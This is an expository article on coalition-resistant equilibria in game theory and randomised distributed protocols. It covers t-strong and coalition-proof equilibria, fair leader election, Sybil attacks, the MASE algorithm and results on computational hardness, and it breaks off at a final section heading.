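# Equilibria that withstand coalitions: the t-strong equilibrium and its high-probability version for randomised protocols

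## Why an outcome that is stable for one player may fall to a group

In game theory, a t-strong equilibrium is a way of playing a game in which no group of up to t players can all gain by deviating together. It extends the Nash equilibrium, which rules out only gains by a single player acting alone. The economist Robert Aumann introduced the idea, for groups of any size, in 1959. Computer scientists took it up decades later, when they began to design network protocols for machines whose owners pursue their own interests. In *Rational Fair Consensus in the GOSSIP Model*, Clementi, Gualà and colleagues (2017) relaxed it for protocols that make random choices. Their "high-probability" version compares the players' payoffs only over a set of executions whose total probability is close to 1.

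### Profiles, payoffs and the prisoner's dilemma

Each player in a game chooses a strategy, a plan for every situation that can arise, and receives a payoff, a number that measures how much the player values the result. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player. Mixed, or randomised, strategies leave part of the choice to chance, so a profile that contains them can lead to several results with different probabilities. Players then compare expected payoffs, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

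A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise their own expected payoff by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes it intuitively as a possible steady state of play, in which each player has correct beliefs about the others and responds to them as well as possible. The concept is appealing partly because John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and finitely many deterministic strategies has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise.

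The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, use the following payoffs, with player 1's payoff first in each pair:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 defects | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability p. Player 1 then expects 0.6p from cooperating and p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p from defecting. Defecting is better by 0.2 + 0.2p, which is positive for every p, and the same holds for player 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. A player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 0.2 to 0, but if both switch, each rises to 0.6. The Nash condition does not rule out this joint move because it covers only deviations by one player.

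A coalition is a group of players who choose their strategies together while everyone else keeps to the profile, and a deviation is any change of strategy away from the profile. Mutual defection is stable against a deviation by either player alone, but not against a coalition of both. Under mutual cooperation, either player can raise their payoff from 0.6 to 1 by defecting alone. Liu and colleagues point out that no profile in this game is stable against both single players and the pair.

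The joint deviation in the prisoner's dilemma makes everyone better off, but a group's deviation can also hurt the players outside it, as in a game that Halpern describes. Each of n players picks 0 or 1. If everyone picks 0, everyone gets 1. If exactly two players pick 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. In every other case, all the players get nothing. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who picks 1 alone falls from 1 to 0. Yet any two players can double their payoffs by picking 1 together. With 100 players, the pair gains 2 in total and the other 98 players lose 98 in total.

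### A protocol as a strategy profile

In distributed computing, a protocol is a set of rules that specify what each machine on a network sends, when it sends it and when it stops. *Fair Leader Election for Rational Agents in Asynchronous Rings and Networks* (Yifrach and Mansour, 2018) describes protocols in terms of game theory. A processor's strategy is a function that takes the processor's identifier, its private random bits and all the messages it has received so far, and determines which messages it sends next and whether it stops with some output. A protocol is a list of n such functions, one for each processor, so it is a strategy profile. A processor deviates by running different software. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) describes the protocol as the strategy that the designer recommends, and the game as all the possible departures from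 it.

An execution is one complete run of the protocol with all its random choices fixed. If 1,000 agents toss one coin each and nothing else is random, the protocol has 2^1000 possible executions. The result of each execution gives every agent a payoff, and an agent's expected payoff is its average payoff over all executions.

Some of those executions will go badly by bad luck, so the designers of randomised protocols usually promise success "with high probability", meaning with probability at least 1 − 1/n^c for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of agents. For 1,000 agents, the chance of failure is at most one in 1,000 if c = 1, one in a million if c = 2, and about 3 per cent if c = 0.5. The constant has to stay the same as the network grows, so the chance of failure must shrink. A protocol that fails 1 per cent of the time at every network size therefore does not succeed with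 high probability. The definition is convenient because it makes small risks easy to combine. If each of n agents runs into trouble with probability at most 1/n², the chance that any of them does is at most n × 1/n², which is 1/n.

### The running example: a fair random choice

The example throughout is the problem that Clementi and colleagues study. Each of n agents initially supports a colour. The agents must all settle on one colour, and each colour must win with a probability equal to its initial share of supporters. If 600 of 1,000 agents support blue, 300 red and 100 green, blue should win with probability 0.6, red with 0.3 and green with 0.1. This fairness condition is stricter than that of ordinary consensus, where the winner need only be a colour that some agent supported at the start. A majority vote would meet the ordinary condition, but green would never win. If every agent's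 colour is its own identifier, the task becomes fair leader election, in which each agent becomes the leader with probability 1/n.

An agent gets a payoff of 1 if its colour wins and 0 if another colour wins. If the agents do not agree on a colour, the protocol fails and the payoff is −χ, where χ ≥ 0 is fixed. An agent's expected payoff is therefore the probability that its colour wins, minus χ times the probability of failure. When everyone follows a fair protocol that never fails, a red agent's expected payoff in the example is 0.3.

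Suppose a coalition of red agents finds a trick that raises red's chance of winning to 0.35 but makes the protocol fail in a fraction f of executions. Each member's expected utility is then 0.35 − χf, so the trick benefits them only when f is below 0.005 if χ is 10, but for any f if χ is 0.

The penalty for failure also lets honest agents punish cheating, because an agent that detects it can make the whole protocol fail, which hurts the cheats along with everyone else. Yifrach and Mansour use the same threat in leader election, where they assume that every processor prefers any leader to none. These payoffs leave out the effort of taking part, such as the number of messages an agent sends. The agents in Halpern and Vilaça's *Rational Consensus* (2020) likewise care only about which value wins and strictly prefer agreement to failure.

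In a simple protocol for leader election, each of n agents picks a random number from 1 to n and sends it to everybody. The agents add up the numbers, and the remainder after division by n identifies the leader (a remainder of 0 stands for agent n). If everyone complies, each agent is equally likely to win. But on an asynchronous network, where messages may take any length of time to arrive, one agent can wait until it has seen all the other numbers before choosing its own. With five agents, if the other four numbers add up to 13, an agent that wants agent 4 to win sends 1, since 14 leaves a remainder of 4. Because a single agent can gain by deviating in this way, the protocol is not even a Nash equilibrium.

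Other equilibria fall only to a much larger group. *Distributed Protocols for Leader Election* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018) mentions a trivial Nash equilibrium in which nobody does anything and no leader is elected. In the paper's model, a leader counts as elected only if all n agents agree on it, so only a coalition of all n could break this equilibrium. The smallest coalition that can profit thus ranges from two players in Halpern's game to the entire network here.

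### Why the size of coalitions needs a limit

The t in "t-strong" is the size of the largest coalition that a profile has to withstand. A profile that withstands one cheat may fail against several, so a designer would prefer no limit, but protection is often impossible beyond some size.

Leader election on a ring, where each processor passes messages only to its neighbour, is a good example. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern proposed a protocol that repairs the flaw in the simple sum by making processors delay messages, so that a cheat has committed its own random number by the time it has seen everyone else's. They claimed that the protocol withstands any single cheat, which is true, and also every coalition of fewer than half the processors. Yifrach and Mansour showed that the second claim holds only for coalitions whose members sit next to one another. Members in other positions can decline to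 generate random numbers, which reduces the traffic on the ring and gets them the information early enough to use it. About twice the cube root of n processors, in well-chosen places, can force any outcome. That is 20 processors out of 1,000, or 200 out of a million. Abraham and colleagues accept the correction in the journal version of their paper. Yifrach and Mansour also designed a better protocol, which withstands coalitions up to the order of the square root of n, and found an attack on it by coalitions of that order.

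Other limits apply to every possible protocol. Abraham and colleagues prove that no fair leader election on an asynchronous network can withstand all coalitions of half the agents or more, even when every agent can reach every other directly. The proof assumes that agents have unlimited computing power. With standard cryptography, a protocol can withstand any coalition short of the whole network, provided that a small gain ε from cheating is acceptable.

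Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, map out such limits for the more general problem of when players can replace a trusted go-between by talking among themselves. With 100 players, none of them malicious, the replacement always works against coalitions of up to 33, and nobody needs to know the others' payoffs. Up to 49, it works if the payoffs are known and the players have some way to punish deviators that leaves everybody worse off. From 50 upwards it fails for some games, even with that punishment available and even if small gains are tolerated. Cryptography again moves the limit, to 99, but a small gain may then be possible. These are worst-case results, and in some games the players can replace the go-between even beyond these limits. The paper also sets a demanding standard, under which not even one coalition member may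 profit.

A guarantee that covers only groups up to a certain size can therefore be useful where an unlimited one is impossible. Han and Tao (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, argue that equilibria that withstand groups of every size often do not exist. They study peer prediction, a scheme that pays people for reports, such as labels for online images, based on how well they match other people's reports. A large enough group can earn more by agreeing on one answer in advance, so honest reporting does not withstand every group. Han and Tao calculate the exact group size below which such collusion is unprofitable. In *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (2025), Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues find a similar threshold for majority votes in which two camps want opposite things and nobody knows the relevant facts for certain.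 If no group above a certain fraction of the voters can coordinate, there is a stable way of voting that almost surely delivers what the majority would choose if it knew the facts. The threshold stays above zero even when the majority is barely more than half.

People usually argue that a cap on coalition size is also realistic because large coalitions are hard to form and coordinate. Abraham and colleagues give this reason for their own cap in one sentence, without evidence. Han and Tao add that people tend to collude with friends or others they trust, and that very large groups of voters are unlikely to act together. Han and colleagues are more cautious. They say coordination may stop at a local community or extend as far as a political party, so the right cap depends on the setting.

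*Timing Games in Responsive Consensus Protocols* (2025) gives a reason why coalitions might break up on their own. In the protocols it covers, a rotating leader proposes and the others vote, and a coalition may try to profit from late proposals. Small and medium coalitions would be unstable because their members would want to join other coalitions as well, and a large coalition would contain many members who prefer the honest equilibrium. The argument about small and medium coalitions is informal and assumes that coalitions can neither punish defectors nor notice who has secretly joined another group, so it would not apply to a cartel that keeps good records.

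A more serious objection is that a coalition need not consist of many people. Abraham and colleagues note that one player may "hijack" a number of nodes in a network, threaten their owners, or profit so much from a deviation that he can pay others to join in. It may be easier still to invent the other members. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that without a central authority to certify identities, a single party can pass itself off as many, except under assumptions that no large system can meet. Requiring each identity to prove that it has some computing power does not prevent this, because a party with ten times the resources of the weakest admissible machine can present ten identities. If the checks do not all happen at the same time, it can reuse the same resources for each check and present as many identities as it likes.

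Cryptocurrencies respond by tying influence to a scarce resource, such as computing power or capital, instead of to the number of identities. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scarcity Is Not Enough* that this does not solve the problem, because the owner of a resource that can be accumulated, transferred and reused can keep the influence of many participants indefinitely without paying for it again each period. Mining pools and delegation can then make concentrated control look like many independent participants.

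For a protocol, t counts nodes rather than decision-makers. In the model of Clementi and colleagues, agents cannot lie to each other about their identifiers, which stops one node from posing as another but does not stop one person from owning a thousand nodes. Such an owner does not have to recruit partners or worry that they will defect. The guarantee that Clementi and colleagues prove covers coalitions that grow more slowly than n/log n, where n is the number of nodes. Any fixed share of the nodes, even 1 per cent, eventually exceeds that limit, so the theorem will eventually stop covering a party that keeps buying nodes in step with the network's growth.

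## Strong equilibrium: no group can make all its members better off

A cap on coalition size determines which groups a profile has to withstand. We also need to define when a group's deviation succeeds, because some members may gain while others lose. In 1959, Aumann proposed treating a deviation as a threat only if every member of the coalition gains.

### The condition

Write u_i(σ) for player i's expected payoff under the profile σ. Write u_i(τ_C, σ_−C) for the same player's expected payoff when the members of a coalition C switch to the joint strategy τ_C and everyone else keeps to σ. The profile σ is a t-strong equilibrium if:

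for every coalition C with 1 ≤ |C| ≤ t and every joint strategy τ_C, there is a member i of C with u_i(τ_C, σ_−C) ≤ u_i(σ).

Aumann's original concept, strong equilibrium, is the case t = n. Different deviations may leave different members no better off. For example, a pair may have one deviation that benefits only the first player and another that benefits only the second, and the profile still meets the condition for that pair as long as no deviation benefits both.

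When t = 1, each coalition has one member, so the condition reduces to u_i(τ_i, σ_−i) ≤ u_i(σ) for every player i and every strategy τ_i, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. When t = n, the coalitions include the set of all players, so the condition also rules out any profile that everybody would be better off leaving together, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The leader-election protocol in which nobody does anything is an extreme case, because it is (n − 1)-strong but not n-strong.

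The definition also depends on whether the members of a coalition can correlate their choices. Suppose a pair gets 0.9 each under the profile, and can jointly force either a result worth 2 to the first member and 0 to the second, or the reverse. Neither result makes both better off. But if the two can toss a shared coin to choose between them, each expects 1, and the profile is no longer 2-strong. Machines that exchange messages can easily share a coin toss, so for protocols it is safer to allow correlated choices.

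### Why everyone in the coalition has to gain

The argument for requiring every member to gain is that a player who gains nothing from a deviation has no reason to join it, and without that player the deviation does not happen. Members who do not need to change strategy can stay out, and if the others all still gain, the smaller coalition already breaks the equilibrium.

In the fair random choice problem, this condition makes some coalitions harmless. Suppose 300 agents support red, 700 support blue, and there is no third colour. The two colours' chances of winning add up to at most 1, and a failed protocol gives nobody a payoff above 0, so a coalition with agents of both colours cannot raise the expected payoff of all its members. A trick that favours red but needs the help of one blue agent therefore does not count as a threat. With green as a third colour, red and blue agents can gain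 together at green's expense.

The argument is weaker when members can be indifferent. A strong equilibrium does not rule out a deviation that makes one member better off and leaves another exactly as well off, and the second member might join as a favour. Liu and colleagues distinguish a "strictly strong" version, which excludes deviations that hurt no member and help at least one. The argument also assumes that members cannot pay each other. If one member gains 10 and another loses 1, the first could pay the second 2 and both would be better off. The argument does not apply to a person who owns several nodes, because the owner cares about the nodes' total payoff and not about whether each node does better.

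### Games without a strong equilibrium

The main objection to strong equilibrium is that many games don't have one. The prisoner's dilemma has none even if the players may use correlated strategies, where a go-between draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player which action to take. Ordinary mixed strategies are the special case in which the players' actions are drawn independently.

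Let a be the probability that both players cooperate, b that only player 1 does, c that only player 2 does, and d that both defect. If player 1 ignores the instructions and always defects, the payoffs in the table above give a gain of 0.4 when both would have cooperated and 0.2 when only player 1 would have, so the expected gain is 0.4a + 0.2b. Player 2's expected gain from always defecting is 0.4a + 0.2c. In an equilibrium neither gain can be positive, so a, b and c must all be zero and both players always defect. Both would do better by switching to cooperation together, so this game has a 1-strong equilibrium but no 2-strong one.

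Liu and colleagues say the problem arises because one player can belong to several coalitions with incompatible aims. Alone, player 1 wants to defect, but as a member of the pair, player 1 wants both to cooperate. Coalition-proof equilibrium disregards the joint move to cooperation because it is not self-enforcing, since each member would then prefer to defect.

The objection is more damaging for an economist predicting how people will play a given game than for a protocol designer. The economist is left without a prediction, but the designer can settle for a smaller t, or change the rules or penalties until a t-strong equilibrium exists.

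### Games that have one

Some familiar situations do have strong equilibria. For example, if one candidate in an election would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote, it is a strong equilibrium for everybody to vote for that candidate. A coalition could make all its members better off only by electing a rival they all prefer. But the voters who prefer any given rival are a minority, and everyone else still votes for the original candidate, who therefore wins.

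Another example is congestion games, in which players choose among shared resources, such as roads, and their payoffs depend on how many others use the same ones. If each driver picks one road and extra traffic never makes a road better, every Nash equilibrium is strong. Suppose a coalition deviates from such an equilibrium. If some road ends up with more drivers than before, at least one member has moved onto it. That member does no better than by moving there alone, which would not have been profitable. If no road ends up with more drivers, every road carries the same number as before, so the members have only traded places. Their combined payoff is unchanged, so they cannot all have gained.

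Liu and colleagues cite efficient algorithms by Holzman and Law-Yone (1997) and by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz (2006) for congestion games that meet certain conditions. Some conditions are needed, because the prisoner's dilemma can be written as a congestion game in which each player uses several resources at once.

Nessah and Tian (2014) found more general conditions for games in which players choose from a continuous range, such as an amount of effort. Each player's range must be closed, bounded and convex, and the payoffs must be continuous and concave. The most demanding condition, coalition consistency, gives each coalition a fixed set of weights for its members. For any current profile, there must be a single new profile in which every coalition maximises its weighted total payoff, given what the outsiders do in the current one. A fixed-point theorem then yields a profile at which every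 coalition is already at its maximum. No coalition can make all its members better off there, because that would raise its weighted total.

For example, let player 1 choose x between 1/3 and 2, and player 2 choose y between 3/4 and 2. Their payoffs are 1 + y − x² and 1 + x − y², so a higher choice lowers a player's own payoff and raises the other's. Acting alone, each player chooses their minimum. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted sum of their payoffs is also largest at x = 1/3 and y = 3/4, so no joint move makes both better off, and these choices form a strong equilibrium. This result depends on the lower limits. If both players could go down to 0, each would choose 0 alone and get 1, but moving together to 0.5 would give each 1.25, so the game would have no strong equilibrium.

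### Optimal colourings that a coalition can upset

The Max-k-Cut game is a natural test of whether a profile with the highest possible total payoff is safe from coalitions when players' interests are closely linked. Each player is a radio transmitter that picks one of k channels, and some pairs of transmitters interfere if they share a channel. A transmitter's payoff is the number of its potential interferers on other channels. Each pair of potential interferers on different channels adds 1 to both of their payoffs, so the total payoff is highest when the number of conflicts is lowest. In graph terms, each assignment of channels is a colouring.

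An optimal assignment is always a Nash equilibrium, because a transmitter that raises its payoff by switching alone reduces the total number of conflicts by the same amount. This does not carry over to coalitions, because removing a conflict between two members benefits both, while a new conflict with an outsider harms only one member. A coalition can therefore gain by replacing conflicts between its members with conflicts with outsiders.

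With two channels, every optimal assignment is still a strong equilibrium. For three or more, Carosi and colleagues showed in 2019 that optimal assignments withstand every coalition of up to five transmitters, and Garuglieri and colleagues raised this to seven in 2024. Gogoi (2026), in *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games*, disproved the conjecture that they withstand coalitions of any size, for every number of channels from three up. The counterexample for three channels has 91 transmitters and an optimal assignment with 24 conflicts, 16 of them within one group of 16 transmitters. If those 16 switch channels together, all their internal conflicts disappear, while their conflicts with outsiders rise from 8 to 24. Each member then has one fewer conflict, the outsiders have 16 more between them, and the total is still 24.

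Gogoi does not claim that 16 is the size of the smallest coalition whose members can all gain by changing channels together from an optimal assignment. For three or more channels, the largest t for which every optimal assignment is t-strong therefore lies between 7 and 15. If some conflicts matter more than others, the guarantee is much weaker, since even a coalition of four can sometimes make all its members better off.

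An optimal assignment is a strong equilibrium if no transmitter has more than 2k − 1 potential interferers, which with three channels means no more than five. In equilibrium, each transmitter then has at most one interferer on its own channel, so any coalition has at most half as many internal conflicts as members. To upset an optimal assignment, a coalition needs at least as many internal conflicts as members. It remains open whether every unweighted Max-k-Cut game has a strong equilibrium, because Gogoi's example shows only that one particular optimum is not one.

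### Contracts that create a strong equilibrium

When a game has no strong equilibrium, the players may be able to change the game. Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, proposes that players sign an agreement beforehand to give up part of their own payoff if they defect, with nobody else receiving it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of 0.5 is enough. A defector then gets 0.5 against a cooperator and −0.3 against a defector, while a cooperator still gets 0.6 and 0. Each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and no other outcome gives the pair a total as high as 1.2. Mutual cooperation is therefore a strong equilibrium, in which neither player incurs the penalty.

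Fligler extends this to n players with any finite number of strategies, ranked from most to least cooperative. The game counts as a prisoner's dilemma if, whenever some players' choices are fixed and at least two players remain, those who remain still face a prisoner's dilemma. The penalty for a strategy is the sum of the most a player could gain at each step away from full cooperation, plus a little extra. If full cooperation gives the highest total payoff, the penalties make it the only strong equilibrium, even if outside constraints later remove some strategies. "Strong" is stricter here than in Aumann's condition, because no coalition can raise even its total payoff, so side payments between members do not help.

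If the penalty went to another player instead of disappearing, the two could profit from a defection. In one of Fligler's examples, three players get 7, 7 and 11 if all cooperate, and 16, 5 and 3 if only player 1 defects. Suppose player 1 must pay player 2 a fine of 10 for defecting. Player 1 would then get only 6 from defecting, and so would not defect alone. But player 2 would get 15, and could offer player 1 a payment of 2 to defect. They would end up with 8 and 13 instead of 7 each.

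The result does not extend to every game in which cooperation is best overall. In another example, which is not a prisoner's dilemma, penalties make full cooperation the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the three players 8 each. Any two players who defect together still get 9 each, so the penalties deter individuals but not pairs.

The scheme also needs someone who can take a defector's forfeited payoff and keep it from the other players. If the contract takes effect only when everyone signs, signing is every player's best choice. In an open network with no authority to collect penalties, the difficulty would be enforcing such a contract, not getting people to sign it.

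### How hard it is to tell whether one exists

There is probably no quick way to find out whether an arbitrary game has a strong equilibrium. According to Liu and colleagues' survey of earlier work, Conitzer and Sandholm (2008) proved that the question is NP-complete even for symmetric games with two players. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be quickly translated into it. A quick method for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve all of them quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

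Berthelsen and Hansen (2022) showed that with three players the question is ∃R-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class ∃R contains all of NP and may be larger, so there may be no quick way to check a proposed answer. Part of the extra difficulty is that the probabilities in a three-player equilibrium can be irrational.

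Limiting the size of coalitions does not necessarily make it easier to decide whether a strong equilibrium exists. Rahn and Schäfer (2015) studied graph coordination games, in which players on a network want to match their neighbours. In these games the problem is NP-complete, even if only coalitions of some constant size can deviate. When the network is a tree, an efficient algorithm finds a strong equilibrium.

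### Minimising the largest average gain

Liu and colleagues respond to these difficulties by no longer requiring that the gain from deviating be zero. They look for the correlated strategy that makes the largest gain available to any coalition as small as possible. For a correlated strategy π, they define its coalition exploitability as

max over coalitions S and joint actions â_S of (1/|S|) × Σ_{i ∈ S} E[u_i(â_S, a_−S) − u_i(a)],

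where a is the combination of actions drawn from π. The sum is the coalition's total gain when its members take the actions â_S instead of their instructions, and dividing by |S| gives the average gain per member. A strategy that minimises this quantity is a minimum average-strong equilibrium, or MASE. The list of coalitions can include all groups or only those of up to t players. A minimum always exists, because the exploitability varies continuously with π and the set of correlated strategies is closed and bounded.

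In the prisoner's dilemma, the MASE tells one player to cooperate and the other to defect, and a fair coin decides who does which.

| | Largest gain for one player | Largest average gain for the pair | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss decides who defects | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

No strategy does better than 0.1. In the notation used earlier, the average of the two players' gains from always defecting is 0.4a + 0.1(b + c). The pair's average gain from switching to full cooperation is 0.4 − 0.4a − 0.3(b + c). These averages add up to 0.4 − 0.2(b + c), which is at least 0.2, so one of them must be at least 0.1.

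The result is less stable than its name suggests. A player told to cooperate knows that the other will defect, and can get 0.2 instead of 0 by defecting too. The MASE is a compromise that leaves every coalition with a small incentive to deviate. That may be good enough if deviating has some drawback that the payoffs leave out, but the definition doesn't ensure this.

The average also differs from Aumann's criterion, under which a deviation counts only if every member gains. If one member gains 1 and another loses 0.2, the average gain is 0.4, although the second member would refuse to take part without compensation. Liu and colleagues justify the average by assuming that members can share their gains. The closest analogue of Aumann's condition would minimise the gain of the member who gains least. Liu and colleagues show that even approximating this to within 1/N², for N players, is NP-hard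 in games with relatively few combinations of actions. They chose the average partly because it is easier to compute.

#### The algorithm

The method treats the search as a game between a "correlator", which proposes instructions for all the players, and a "deviator", which picks a coalition and a joint deviation for it. The deviator wins whatever the coalition gains on average, and the correlator loses the same amount. In each round, both choose the option that would have done best against all of the opponent's past choices, after adding random noise to the scores. The noise keeps their choices from changing too sharply between rounds. After T rounds, the average of the correlator's choices is close to a MASE, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

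The algorithm uses the structure of the game to avoid listing every possible combination of instructions, of which there are 2^50, about a quadrillion, for fifty players with two actions each. It draws a graph that connects two players whenever both can affect some player's payoff. It then divides the graph into small overlapping groups that form a tree, finds the best choices within each group, and combines them so that they agree for players who belong to more than one group. The running time grows exponentially only with the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree, which ranges from 1 for a tree to N − 1 for a graph in which every pair of N players is connected. The time also grows in proportion to the number of coalitions considered. With 1,000 players there are about 167 million groups of up to three, so in large games the computation is slow even with a modest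 cap on coalition size.

In experiments, standard learning algorithms ended at mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. When Liu and colleagues ran such algorithms on random games, the gain available to some coalition of at most two players increased with the size of the game. This suggests that play which is close to stable against individuals can become more vulnerable to pairs as a game grows, although the evidence covers only random games.

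#### What the hardness results still support

An approximate MASE is NP-hard to compute in general, even if only single players can deviate and the permitted error shrinks only polynomially with the number of players. There are efficient methods for finding a correlated strategy from which no single player gains by committing in advance to another action, but they can stop once the gain is zero or less. A MASE is harder to find because it requires the smallest possible gain, which may be well below zero.

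Liu and colleagues also derived a finer lower bound. If the strong exponential time hypothesis is true, no algorithm can substantially improve on their own algorithm's exponential dependence on treewidth. The hypothesis concerns the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a logical formula. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps, and under the hypothesis no method does substantially better once the formula's clauses are long enough. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, with a computer-checked version, that refutes the weaker exponential time hypothesis and therefore the strong version, so the lower bound no longer has support. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation.

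The treewidth bound may still be true despite the refutation, because a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. It may also be possible to prove the bound from a weaker assumption. Liu and colleagues state the hypothesis for formulas in general, while the new algorithm covers only formulas whose clauses have a fixed maximum length. The algorithm for MASE remains correct, and the NP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis. The refutation also provides no practical shortcut. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

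The treewidth method would not help with protocols like the fair random choice. Any agent may be able to make the whole protocol fail, which changes everyone's payoff, so the graph connects every agent to every other. With 1,000 agents the treewidth is 999, and even with two strategies per agent the running time would be on the order of 2^1000. Designers therefore have to prove by hand that such a protocol is t-strong.

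## Coalition-proof equilibrium: counting only agreements that would hold

Under Aumann's condition, a coalition can upset a profile even if its members would then cheat each other, as both players would after agreeing to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed disregarding such deviations. They considered players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. Such players will carry out only self-enforcing agreements, which no participant would gain by breaking. A Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing against single players. But players who can talk can also agree in groups to break a wider agreement, so an agreement must also withstand deviations by subgroups, counting only those deviations that are themselves self-enforcing.

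Forbidding players to talk rarely stops them from coordinating. *On Perfectly Coalition-proof Nash Equilibria* points out that in real life players almost always have some direct or indirect means of communicating.

### The definition, from one player upwards

The definition is recursive, so the test for n players uses the results for smaller games. In a game with one player, a strategy is coalition-proof if no other strategy gives that player a higher payoff.

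In a two-player game, fixing one player's strategy leaves the other with a one-player game. A profile is self-enforcing if each player's strategy is coalition-proof in the one-player game left by the other's strategy. This means that neither can gain by deviating alone, so the self-enforcing profiles are the Nash equilibria. A self-enforcing profile is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing profile is better for both players. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so it is coalition-proof. Every two-player game with finitely many actions has a coalition-proof equilibrium, because it has a Nash equilibrium, and no Nash equilibrium can be better for both players than one with the highest total payoff.

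In a three-player game, fixing one player's strategy leaves the other two in a two-player game. A profile of the three-player game is self-enforcing if no player can gain by deviating alone and no pair can move to another Nash equilibrium of their two-player game that both prefer. It is coalition-proof if, in addition, no other self-enforcing profile is better for all three. With four players, the test also covers groups of three, and so on.

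Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, proved that coalition-proof equilibrium can equivalently be defined in terms of deviations. Any deviation by a single player counts as self-enforcing. A deviation by a larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits all of that group's members. A profile is coalition-proof if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that makes every member better off. A strong equilibrium rules out all deviations that make every member better off, self-enforcing or not, so every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, but the prisoner's dilemma shows that the reverse is false.

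### Pirates who might betray each other

*Making a Nash Equilibrium Resilient to Coalitions* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) describes a game in which three pirates have 300 coins and each decides whether to cooperate or defect. If exactly two defect, they get 150 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, all three get 100. Cooperation by all three is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not coalition-proof. Two pirates can gain by defecting together, and neither would then go back to cooperating, because that pirate would get 100 instead of 150.

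Now suppose the pirates have a third option, to betray, which makes a difference only when exactly two of them do not cooperate. If one of those two betrays and the other defects, the betrayer kills the defector and takes all the coins. If both betray, they kill each other and the third pirate gets everything. While pirate 3 cooperates, the other two face these payoffs, with 0 for a dead pirate:

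| | Pirate 2 cooperates | Pirate 2 defects | Pirate 2 betrays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate 1 cooperates | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Pirate 1 defects | 100, 100 | 150, 150 | 0, 300 |
| Pirate 1 betrays | 100, 100 | 300, 0 | 0, 0 |

The plan to defect together fails, because either pirate could get 300 instead of 150 by betraying the other. Choosing at random does not help. If there is any chance that one pirate defects, the other does better by betraying than by defecting, so in a Nash equilibrium of this table at least one of the two never defects. The other then has nobody to rob and cannot expect more than 100. The pair could toss a coin to decide who betrays and who defects, which would give each 150 on average, but the one chosen to defect would know he was about to die and would cooperate instead.

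The three pirates cannot all gain together either, since they already share all the coins. With the new option, cooperation by all three is coalition-proof but still not a strong equilibrium.

### Games without a coalition-proof equilibrium

Coalition-proof equilibria exist more often than strong ones, but with three players they can also fail to exist. Moreno and Wooders use a game by Einy and Peleg that amounts to a choice of partners. Each player names one of the other two. If two players name each other, they share 5 and the third gets nothing. If no two do, nobody gets anything. The shares depend on the pair:

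| Pair | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose players 1 and 2 have paired up. Player 2 would rather be paired with 3 than with 1, and player 3 would rather be paired with 2 than with no one, so they name each other. Neither can then do better alone, so the deviation is self-enforcing. But player 3 prefers player 1, who has no partner and agrees to pair up. Player 1 would then rather return to player 2.

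In the game's only Nash equilibrium in which every player expects more than 0, each has a 0.6 probability of naming the partner with whom he would get 3. Each player's expected payoff is 1.2, and any two can do better by naming each other for certain. Correlated strategies do not prevent such deals either. Moreno and Wooders show that in any correlated equilibrium the worst-off player expects at most 5/3. The player who would get 3 by joining him expects at most 13/5. The two therefore gain by pairing up, and neither would then break the deal.

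The result is less bleak if the players can bargain over the shares. Moldovanu (1992), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*, studied a procedure in which a player proposes a coalition and a division, and the others it includes accept or refuse. When every division among the three leaves some group able to do better by itself, a coalition-proof equilibrium of the bargaining can lead only to a deal between two players, at shares that the game's payoffs determine uniquely.

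### Players who can correlate their choices

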